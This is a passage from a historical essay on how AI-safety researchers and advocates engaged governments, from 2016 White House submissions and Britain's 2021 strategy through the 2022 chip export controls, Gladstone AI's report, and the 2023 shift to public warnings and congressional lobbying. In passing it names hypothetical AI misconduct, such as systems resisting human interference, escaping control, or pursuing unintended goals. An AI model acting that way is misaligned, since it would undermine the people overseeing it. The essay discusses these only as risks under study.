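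In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The evidence that CSET influenced the decision is circumstantial. Wiblin suggested to Toner in 2025 that CSET was one of the groups whose analysis had led to the controls, and she did not dispute it. She told 80,000 Hours that in 2019 CSET had examined talent, data and computing power as the inputs to AI, and had found a solid case for controlling certain chip-making equipment, which she said the government had since done. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and American firms make most of the software for designing chips. China could not easily buy these elsewhere, so controls would slow its chip industry and keep it dependent on American chips.

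Matheny's move to the White House gave CSET's ideas another possible route into policy. CSET also worked closely with the Biden administration on related controls on American investment abroad, asking officials what data they would need to enforce them. None of this shows that officials adopted the October rules because of CSET. They also had similar advice from elsewhere, since security hawks as well as effective altruists tend to favour export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

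In response to the criticism, Toner says the rivalry already existed. She said that by 2015 at the latest, China assumed the United States would try to cut it off, and that American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during the first Trump administration confirmed this assumption. She thinks the equipment controls, on which CSET's research focused, probably antagonised China very little. She is less sure about the chip controls, but notes that China did not retaliate much at the time. She also told ChinaTalk that American security officials had organised their work around competition with China, and that AI was only one part of it.

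That is fairly persuasive about who started the rivalry, but less so about whether the controls made competition over AI more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 40% risk of disaster. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 50%. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Toner's claim that China resented the equipment controls very little is therefore crucial to her defence, but hard to check.

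Toner's own account also supports part of the criticism. American officials first justified the chip controls by pointing to China's military and its human rights abuses. Toner told 80,000 Hours that this never matched the controls well, because drones use much smaller chips and surveillance tools such as image recognition do not need enormous data centres. The controls made sense to her as a way to limit China's ability to build very advanced AI, a justification officials turned to only later. CSET did not write the government's justification. But officials had never agreed on what the controls were for, which made it easier for David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, to redefine winning against China as having a larger share of the chip market. Under that definition, selling China more chips counted as success.

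## Those who raised AGI with governments before ChatGPT

CSET left AGI out of its advice to officials, but other people raised the subject with governments before and after its founding. In 2016 several AI safety institutes wrote to the White House about it. British researchers advised their government on threats to human survival, and in 2021 that government promised to take the risk from AGI seriously. From 2020 two brothers with a background in AI start-ups warned American officials that much more powerful systems were coming. These cases can help test whether telling governments about AGI tends to start races.

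### What researchers told the White House

In mid-2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI and asked the public for written comments, receiving 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts the responses that dealt with long-term risks, including those from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.

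They wrote openly about advanced AI. Andrew Critch of MIRI used the term AGI and argued that the people who build it will need a "security mindset", the habit of searching for ways a system might fail. Bostrom, replying for FHI, listed four research problems that he called "shovel ready", including how to build an AI that has no incentive to resist human interference. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained in its main submission that researchers were worried about a system pursuing its programmed goals too well when those goals were not what people had intended, not about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. He compared the problem to writing a tax code, where people exploit whatever the drafters failed to foresee.

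Soares also warned that engineers who feared "losing a race to the finish" would have more reason to cut corners on safety, so he suggested that governments encourage developers to cooperate, perhaps across national borders. But he left out the power claim. MIRI told the White House only that advanced AI could be dangerous and that rushing would make it more dangerous.

Officials also heard from sceptics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, told them that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold research back. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". In industry, the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding, but Manuel Beltran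 of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

### Little impact on current policy

The White House published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council defined AGI, described how an intelligence explosion might happen, and acknowledged the fear that humans could end up "extinct at worst". But it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

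One reason was that the council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. The officials who signed the cover letter called it very unlikely that machines would match humans across the board within 20 years, by 2036. That is hard to reconcile with a survey the council itself cited, in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, only four years after that period ends. The council considered such forecasts highly uncertain, and recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, when it actually took four decades.

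The council also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This is a better argument, and although officials set aside the idea of superintelligence, they gave the researchers much of what they wanted. Soares had asked for research and recommended against broad regulation, and MIRI called the council's recommendations on AGI "reasonable". The argument would have been weaker against a request that made sense only if AGI was coming, such as a treaty to limit its development, but MIRI had mentioned international cooperation only as a long-term aim.

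The subcommittee that wrote the report included the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and one of its jobs was to watch for important milestones in AI. This might have made people who feared attracting the attention of security agencies uneasy. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how they would know that AGI was approaching. Some suggested waiting for a single system that could do many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others would look for one method that replaced several existing ones, or for progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to a different problem. The council also thought the government should monitor AI abroad because of its "strategic importance". This interest covered all kinds of AI and, publicly at least, led to monitoring rather than a programme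 to build AGI.

President Barack Obama discussed the subject that autumn in an interview with *Wired*, which the Future of Humanity Institute excerpted on its website. When an interviewer raised Bostrom's and Elon Musk's concerns, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to concentrate on hostile actors who might use specialised AI to break into important systems. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he added that it would be prudent to have benchmarks for recognising when general intelligence was approaching, perhaps in three or five decades, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out".

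The interviewer also asked whether AI might create a new kind of arms race. Obama answered that international norms and ways of verifying them were in their infancy, and that America should offer to restrain itself if others would do the same, though he doubted that Russia, China and Iran shared its values. He was talking about cybersecurity as much as AI. Still, he had heard of superintelligence, and when asked directly about a race, he talked about mutual restraint. People who argued for silence had expected governments to respond differently.

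Some observers suspected that officials were more worried than they let on. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council for likening AI's promise to that of mobile computing, when he thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison. He suspected that the staff knew better and wanted to avoid alarming the public. Megan Smith, Obama's former chief technology officer and one of the two officials who signed the cover letter, did sound less relaxed after leaving office. Shen (2017) reported her saying that the "robot apocalypse" Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about "could happen". She proposed broadening participation in technology and thinking harder about values. Her remark is weak evidence of concealment, because someone can consistently believe that a catastrophe is possible and that it is decades away.

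### Hillary Clinton and the Iowa town hall

Hillary Clinton recalled in her memoir, *What Happened* (2017), that technologists such as Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates had warned that AI could one day be "an existential security threat". Every visit to Silicon Valley during her 2016 presidential campaign left her more worried. She wrote that her staff "lived in fear that I'd start talking about 'the rise of the robots'" at a town hall in Iowa, and that maybe she should have done so.

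The fear of looking foolish that kept some researchers quiet evidently affected politicians too. Clinton's staff could have believed AGI was possible and still wanted her to avoid the subject because of how it would sound to voters. This barrier would have remained even if every AI safety researcher had lobbied her, which suggests that at least some of the official silence was not caused by what researchers withheld.

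Her account is limited as evidence because she published it after losing the election, when speaking candidly about robots could no longer lose her votes, and because existential risk was only part of her concern. Manning, in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*, reports that in the book she traces her worries to "a series of alarming conversations with leading technologists" and dwells on jobs, such as truckers' and taxi drivers'. Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* reports that in an interview about the memoir that November, she also objected to how much personal data technology companies were collecting. In the passage on robots, she asked policymakers to keep up with technology but did not propose a policy.

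The people who alarmed her seem to have come from the industry rather than from the cautious institutes. Researchers at MIRI or FHI could do little, by staying quiet, to keep the idea from a presidential candidate who was hearing it in Silicon Valley.

### Britain's 2021 strategy

The British government was more receptive, at least on paper. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, and the government would monitor progress in AI more precisely. It also promised to work with "national security, defence, and leading researchers" to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks, and to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

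Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge had been talking to officials for some time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, according to *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published it three months before the strategy. Ord's co-author, Angus Mercer, ran the centre and had been a government policy adviser. In an account of its own influence submitted to the REF, the national assessment of university research, CSER counted more than 35 workshops that brought academics together with government representatives and others.

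They made specific requests. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord told a parliamentary inquiry that there was very roughly a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He asked the government to appoint a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, as part of a scheme that would cost at least £8.26 million, and thought philanthropists might contribute about £5 million more. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* urged Parliament to make sure that official risk assessments could cope with global catastrophes and threats to human existence. Carrick Flynn had argued in 2017 that most policy proposals should wait until the strategic questions about AI were clearer. Ord and his colleagues partly avoided that problem by proposing arrangements for handling extreme risks of any kind, which a government could set up without knowing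 how AGI would develop.

The strategy does not explain where its sentence on AGI came from, though it credits the AI Council, an independent group of experts, with a key role in the document as a whole. Ord's access and the timing of *Future Proof* make it likely that researchers concerned with existential risk had some influence, but neither proves that they did. In a joint response, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh commended the government, offered FHI's and CSER's help, and told it to back up its commitments with money in the coming spending review. CSER stayed in contact with the government. On 27 September, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) submitted *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* to the Cabinet Office as evidence on a planned national resilience strategy, which according to the AI strategy would review the government's approach to emerging technologies.

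Policy on AGI that followed before 2023 is harder to find. The main promise on regulation was a White Paper due in early 2022, which appeared in March 2023. The options were to remove burdens on business, leave AI to existing sector regulators, or add some cross-sector principles. None of them was designed for AGI. The promises that did concern AGI were mostly to coordinate, assess and monitor, which officials can do or neglect without outsiders noticing. Britain hosted its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

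The same strategy aimed to make Britain "an AI and science superpower". The government had in mind the broad economic and scientific benefits of AI and mentioned AGI only as a risk, so the phrase is weak evidence that talk of AGI encourages competition.

### Gladstone AI and the State Department

Jeremie and Edouard Harris took a more urgent message to the American government. The brothers had founded an AI company in 2016 and later sold it. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that owed much of its ability to its size. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's 2024 interview *Avoiding extinction* that they concluded making models larger might keep working, and that capabilities could soon improve very quickly. They and their colleagues briefed officials from cabinet secretaries down to working-level staff, and set up a firm, Gladstone AI, in 2021.

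Harris says that about a year before ChatGPT, they "happened upon" a State Department team that understood the importance of larger models. The team later commissioned a study of the risks. GZERO dates the commission to November 2022, but Harris says it came a month before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, and he told VentureBeat it was in October. Either way, the department commissioned the study before ChatGPT had become a public sensation.

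Gladstone's client was the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. At first, apparently by luck, Gladstone was therefore dealing with arms control officials rather than generals. It later held workshops with representatives and weapons experts from across the US government and asked them to look for flaws in its analysis. The analysis's third author, Mark Beall, had been head of AI policy at the Department of Defense.

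Gladstone charged $250,000 and interviewed more than 200 people over about a year, including executives and safety staff at leading AI companies, academics, civil society groups and people sceptical of the risks. In March 2024 it published *Defense in Depth*, which warned of catastrophic risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, up to human extinction. Harris told GZERO that AI companies were racing towards AGI, and that the race was eroding their investment in safety while nobody knew how to ensure control of such systems.

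He described the recommendations as a way to calm that race, help the government detect and respond to AI incidents, and allow development to continue safely at home and abroad. Gladstone wanted the government to use its existing powers first and seek new laws where those fell short. It also proposed building safeguards into AI chips, which could help countries check whether others were following a treaty. These safeguards partly addressed the inspection problem that Carl Shulman had raised in 2009, because the most advanced systems now needed large numbers of specialised chips.

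The reception was mixed. VentureBeat reported that William Falcon, who ran an AI software company, called the claim that open-source AI could cause extinction "very silly". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had written on LessWrong about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI that wants only to make paperclips destroys everything else. This showed that he knew the AI safety community's ideas, but it was not an argument against the study. Another critic wrote that a Twitter poll would be more representative than the interviews. That is a fair complaint about sampling, since Gladstone chose whom to interview, and the proportion who were worried is therefore weak evidence of opinion in the whole field. The complaint matters less for the study's other purpose, which was to find out what well-placed people inside the companies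 knew.

The more awkward problem was political money. Beall, who had co-written the study, had left Gladstone to run Americans for AI Safety, which he called the first super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) devoted to AI safety. His co-founder was a Republican consultant. Beall launched the super PAC on the day the study came out, and said that Gladstone had done a great service but "now, the real work begins". Harris replied that the super PAC was entirely independent, that Gladstone had no part in its timing, and that the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with an interest in the result. VentureBeat's report contains no evidence against this. But Beall was preparing to campaign for laws on the subject he had just assessed for the government as a supposedly neutral expert, and readers had reason to want to know that.

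Harris does not mention in either interview that anyone advised the brothers against briefing officials. They may have heard such advice and not brought it up, or they may have moved in circles where it had little influence, since they came from a start-up rather than one of the institutes. Harris says conversations with friends at OpenAI and other leading companies helped persuade them that the government "needed to be brought up to speed", whereas cautious researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs about AI.

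### Why governments seemed not to mind

Ozzie Gooen asked his question about official indifference on 23 December 2021. By Harris's dates, Gladstone's contact with the State Department had begun about a month earlier. Gooen expected that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would get a reaction, but for AGI he heard only "crickets". There had already been some official reaction. Obama had discussed superintelligence in a magazine, the White House had published its assessment, and the British strategy was three months old. An outsider could not have seen that a team inside the State Department was interested, which supports David Manheim's suggestion that some agencies were paying attention without showing it.

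One participant pointed to the *Wired* interview as evidence that sensible people in government could see the case but had little incentive to act on it. Politicians need to win the next election and keep their allies, and working on a danger 20 years away helps with neither. Jackson Wagner thought AGI was less of a special case than Gooen supposed. SpaceX planned to colonise Mars, cryptocurrency firms hoped to replace national currencies, and fusion companies promised almost unlimited energy, yet governments showed surprisingly little interest in any of these plans. Another participant objected that governments did watch what these industries were already doing, such as launching satellites or helping people evade tax, and ignored only the ambitions they thought unlikely to succeed. This fits AI well, since governments were already investing in and regulating near-term AI, as Haydn Belfield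 noted.

Belfield expected governments to pay attention to transformative AI as it got closer, as they had with nuclear energy, biotechnology and cryptography, but he thought it was probably several decades away. Greg Colbourn replied that Holden Karnofsky had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, and that people told of a similar chance of aliens landing would be preparing urgently. Manheim doubted that, and expected governments to respond even to reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years "by fighting about it and commissioning studies". The State Department commissioned a study on AI less than a year after this exchange.

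### How much the missing race proves

None of these governments visibly began a race to AGI after people told them about it. The White House monitored, the British government made promises, and the State Department paid for research. This counts against the strongest version of the argument for silence, that officials who grasp the idea of AGI are very likely to want their country to get it first. The premise that states did not know about AGI also looks doubtful, at least for the American and British governments.

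However, three cases cannot rule out a smaller risk. If each had an independent 20% chance of starting a race, there would be about a 51% chance that none of them did. At 50% each, it would be about 13%. The three cases are therefore some evidence against a large risk, but someone who feared a one in five chance of provoking a race could still reasonably stay quiet.

Officials also had little reason to race. In 2016 the most impressive systems recognised images and played board games, and the National Science and Technology Council noted that many image-labelling programs could mistake random noise for a particular object. GPT-3 was a large advance, but one participant in Gooen's discussion, who worked in data science, considered it a "cool" language program that did not threaten anyone's control of the world. A government that dismissed warnings when AI systems were weak may respond very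 differently as they become more capable.

The researchers who wrote to the White House presented advanced AI mainly as a safety problem, and Ord and CSER spoke to Parliament about catastrophe. Their experience suggests that governments could hear the extinction claim without starting a race, but it is weak evidence of how governments would have responded to an emphasis on the power claim.

The American chip controls of October 2022 were a competitive step that came after the Harrises' briefings. But Harris does not connect the two, and the government's stated reasons at the time did not concern AGI, so there is little reason to treat the controls as the race that cautious researchers had feared. Gooen had warned in 2021 that government inattention "can change dramatically and quickly, particularly in the United States".

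## 2023, when the caution gave way

The change came within two years. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a meeting on AI by asking his guests how likely it was to cause doomsday. ChatGPT was a major reason for the change. But some people in AI safety had begun to question their own approach a few months before its release, when they argued about whether anyone should try to slow AI down.

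### The argument over slowing down

Slowing AI down would probably require governments to act, so anyone who favoured it had to decide what to tell them. Scott Alexander took up the question in August 2022 in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He imagined oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, since two of its biggest teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Yet many people in the field thought that unaligned AI could end the world and that their best chance was to delay it. The argument was that perhaps they should be less friendly to the companies and agitate for regulation.

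Even bad regulation would do, as long as it was burdensome and hampered the industry. Alexander gave the EU's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power as examples of rules that had effectively stopped an industry. Holden Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that premature regulation would hold back useful AI, but that was much less of an objection for someone who wanted delay above all.

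Alexander also gave reasons to dislike the idea, which Katja Grace (2022) summarised that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Slowing down might mean losing an arms race to less careful countries, coordinating with the whole world seemed very hard, and the field would lose its friends in the companies if it turned hostile. Grace, who surveys AI researchers, thought people had dismissed the subject too quickly. In her experience, they were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but considered it delusional to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She thought there had been "a quasi-taboo on the topic", though she stressed that she knew only her own corner of a large community.

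She listed about ten arguments against slowing AI, along with some less flattering motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy the benefits AI might bring and not wanting to side with Luddites. Nobody she quotes feared that speaking up would alert governments to AGI. Her list does mention a race, but one that was already under way and that the careful side might lose. Because she was listing objections to slowing down rather than reasons for silence, the omission is only mild evidence that the older fear had faded.

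Grace doubted that there was a race in the sense people meant, and used a simple game to show why. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building powerful AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The average payoffs to one player are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
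|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

A player does better to build if the rival builds, since −6 is better than −10, and to hold back if the rival holds back. Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back, which they could not do in an ordinary arms race.

With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is higher. The typical machine learning researcher in her surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, at which a player should always build. However, in the game, extinction is no worse than losing one's wealth to a rival. If extinction were ten times worse than that, mutual restraint would be stable once the risk reached about 8%.

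Grace said that all these parameters were made up, and the game cannot show what a real government would do. It does suggest that officials who know about the prize will behave better if they also know about the danger, which is a reason to warn officials who have already heard about the prize.

She also thought people had too narrow an idea of coordination. Many countries had held back human cloning without an explicit agreement. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She did not find people hard to convince, either. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers and her therapist without much trouble, and when she wrote to a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, about a hundred replied.

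The older view still had defenders. Three days before Grace's essay appeared, Siméon Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid publicising its risks, in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). Like one of Brian Tomasik's readers years earlier, he thought it was hard to explain AI's danger without also explaining its power, so a warning might bring governments into the race sooner. He was only 60% confident that this advice suited short timelines better than long ones. The advice also applied only while governments knew little about AGI. Once they were discussing it, he thought, talking about accidents was probably a good strategy. A LessWrong commenter of the period was similarly torn, and listed as an open question in AI strategy whether anyone could convince powerful actors of the risk without mainly causing them to put more resources into the race.

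Campos expected little from national governments before 2030. He thought the US government would act on extinction risk only with strong public support, and that public opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift that far.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT was three weeks old when Campos and Grace published. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. They described the labs as already in an out-of-control race, so they had little reason to worry that the letter would start one.

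Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in *TIME* that governments should impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Three months earlier, Grace had quoted him as someone who worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading companies.

In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of scientists and public figures. The pause letter had already come out, and Akash Wasil, who helped draft the statement, remembered thinking, "meh, what is an open letter going to do?" He later considered the statement more than a hundred times as useful as many other things he had done.

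CAIS's one-sentence statement mentions the risk of extinction from AI but not the power AI could bring. It also proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about licences, treaties or a pause could all sign it. Researchers had been saying since at least 2017 that they had nothing specific to ask governments for, and the statement gave them a way to raise the risk without a specific request.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the government should license the most capable models. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in July about the danger of losing control of such systems. Schumer's meeting was one of a series of private forums for senators. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, attended and reported that senators and their staff took notes while the guests gave their estimates.

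The British government went furthest in public. In November 2023 it brought governments, companies and researchers together at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They accepted that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and mentioned the problem of controlling it. The declaration did not limit AI development, but in just over two years Britain had gone from one sentence about AGI in a strategy document to a joint text with China.

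### MIRI gives up on waiting for a solution

MIRI (2024) reported in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication during 2023. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood far better what they were doing. If governments were not yet willing to do that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

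Part of the explanation goes back to 2017, when MIRI began a new programme of technical research. By December 2020 Nate Soares had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI spent much of the next year looking for other plans and writing up its reasons for pessimism, mostly for people already working on the problem.

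Three developments in 2023 persuaded MIRI to approach policymakers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and they began to think the world might need few further advances to build something lethal. The public and officials also responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected, and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Finally, respected scientists had begun to speak out, above all Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI.

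MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

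MIRI also explains in the update that it had not tried this sooner because an enforceable international agreement had looked so difficult that, until recently, it had more hope of a technical solution. It doesn't mention fear of drawing governments into a race or concern about information hazards. MIRI might have left out an old reason for discretion when explaining its new policy of frankness, but it had already told the White House in 2016 that advanced AI could be dangerous. The simplest reading is that MIRI used to think governments were unlikely to help, and changed its mind.

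A staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought its real advantage lay in research. In her view, scientific advisers and regulators needed technical arguments grounded in evidence more than public appeals based on philosophy. She also expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

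One reader on LessWrong estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever attacked the alignment problem with original ideas, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, so failure so far was weak evidence that it was hopeless. Another feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, even if the progress was illusory. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf accepted much of this logic. They said their support for government intervention depended heavily on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but they thought the premise was true and that honesty required saying so.

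MIRI's position hardened over the following year. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of 2024, in a passage quoted in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, it called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended such research. This message is hard to reconcile with the power claim, because nobody wins the race if AI kills whoever builds it. In Grace's game, it corresponds to a risk above 90%, at which a player should refrain from building AI regardless of what the rival does.

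### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

Wasil joined CAIS in March 2023 to work on policy. While helping it respond to a US government agency's request for comments on holding AI companies accountable, he wondered how officials would react to his idea of a licensing system for the most advanced AI. He asked officials for their time, and later that year he described the experience in Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on LessWrong.

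He consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk. Most thought such meetings were important and neglected but found the question confusing. Several encouraged him, but one "fairly prominent" person explicitly told him not to go.

He went in May and June with CAIS's approval, though the trip was his own idea. 80,000 Hours' rule is that a significant minority should be able to stop a risky project, and one objection among 10 to 20 people would hardly have been enough to stop his. Rumours still spread that he had acted unilaterally, and he wished he had beforehand circulated a written account of his reasoning and the risks he knew of.

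Wasil sent a short email to staff who handled technology policy, and so many answered that he had between 50 and 70 meetings. He had been prepared for them to say, "ha! Extinction risks? That sounds like sci-fi," but most had no firm opinion about AI. They were busy and eager for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet. Even those who took extinction seriously mostly had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was.

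Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation. He did not, and he came to think that people would have taken him more seriously if he had. About one office in ten was interested in introducing legislation or helping with somebody else's. By the end he had found about four people, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

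These results look good for meetings set up by cold email, but Wasil was judging his own work. He pointed out that staff are supposed to be polite to visitors, and those who replied were presumably more interested than those who did not. He also thought Congress was very unlikely to do much, because most bills die. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 was more sceptical. This person thought that many staff are hired for their skill at seeming to listen, and that the military's interest in AI left less room for new ideas than Wasil believed.

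The meetings are also a weaker test of the old fear than their number suggests. Wasil introduced his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI", listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers, and rarely made them his main point. So even in mid-2023, someone who had gone to Washington to talk about extinction was still holding back some of the argument. He later regretted this and came to favour explaining how AI that automates AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought people had become more willing to hear about that.

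Officials brought up the race themselves, often asking him how to regulate AI without losing to China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already told them two years earlier that AI was a contest between states. But they lacked a reason to think that winning might be dangerous, and by playing down loss of control, he gave them a weaker one than he could have.

Others soon followed him. Wasil helped set up the Center for AI Policy. By the time of the interview *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, its staff had also met more than 50 congressional staffers and were drafting a model bill.

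### Why the change came when it did

Several things changed at nearly the same time, and the people involved disagree about which mattered most. In the comments on Wasil's dialogue, one person thought that AI governance researchers had had very little to ask of government until recently, and cited Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's view that they had needed to do basic research first. This person knew of someone who had been gaining influence in government but quit because the field had nothing for them to ask for. Another participant thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject respectable, and that officials had suddenly begun asking for proposals. Wasil agreed more with the second account. He thought that most of the public proposals had not become much more concrete, and that people were mainly sharing ideas they already had.

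His own trip supports his claim. He arrived with an outline of a licensing system, but officials wanted a bill. If the field had been waiting until its proposals were ready, it would have had more to offer when officials became interested. Research may have mattered more to people who had worked in policy for longer, but demand from officials seems to have come first.

Fear of looking foolish probably faded fastest. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies had said in public what researchers had been embarrassed to tell officials, and Wasil cited the CAIS statement in his meetings as soon as it came out. MIRI called Hinton's and Bengio's statements "pivotal". Neither scientist had been warning the public about extinction a few years earlier, so researchers could not have pointed to them in the same way then.

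Shorter timelines explain less of the change than they seem to. Campos and MIRI both thought AGI might be close, but they drew opposite conclusions. Campos expected governments to be too slow to help and hoped the few leading companies could be persuaded to take care. MIRI did not think a careful company could make AGI safe in time, so it saw no alternative to a halt, which it thought only governments could impose. A shorter timeline makes the choice between companies and governments more urgent, but which one people choose depends on how hopeful they are about technical work.

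The fear of starting a race seems to have faded with less comment. Campos's advice applied only until governments were discussing AGI, which they began to do in 2023. The pause letter described a race between companies as a fact. Yet neither MIRI nor Wasil says that they spoke up because AGI was no longer a secret, or that a fear of starting a race had kept them quiet before. The most likely explanation for the timing is that visible progress led officials to go to researchers with questions. MIRI's despair about alignment explains why it asked for so much more than most.

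### The risk of crying wolf

Some people who shared the concern did not welcome the publicity. Wasil found the AI safety community in Washington too dismissive of newcomers and their policy work, and felt that its culture discouraged him from being direct. He conceded that the community had good reason to fear that clumsy or badly informed people would damage existing efforts. Some of its members would also have lost influence by saying everything they thought. Soares later argued for being much franker with lawmakers, but in 2023 many people in Washington still thought that a careful tone served them better.

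A cautionary post on the EA Forum that year raised a different objection, that the warnings might have succeeded too early. Its author worked on AI risk and did not think raising the alarm had been wrong. But the public was hearing that AI capable of threatening human existence was close, and the author thought it was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than 20 or 30. By 2028 people might have seen many benefits from AI, and harms of the kind AI ethics specialists were already describing, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had risked their reputations in 2023 would look silly, and it would become harder to persuade anyone of the real danger just as it approached.

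The author wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to explain why preparation had to begin anyway. The author also wanted them to seek common ground with AI ethics specialists, who might well look right in five years. Finally, the author warned them not to assume that everybody now agreed, since most AI researchers probably still did not see extinction as a serious and imminent concern.

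One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would look back on the warnings as a false alarm. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive systems would mostly be useful, and that the more people benefited from them without seeing a disaster, the more readily they would believe the "doomers" had tried to delay something harmless.

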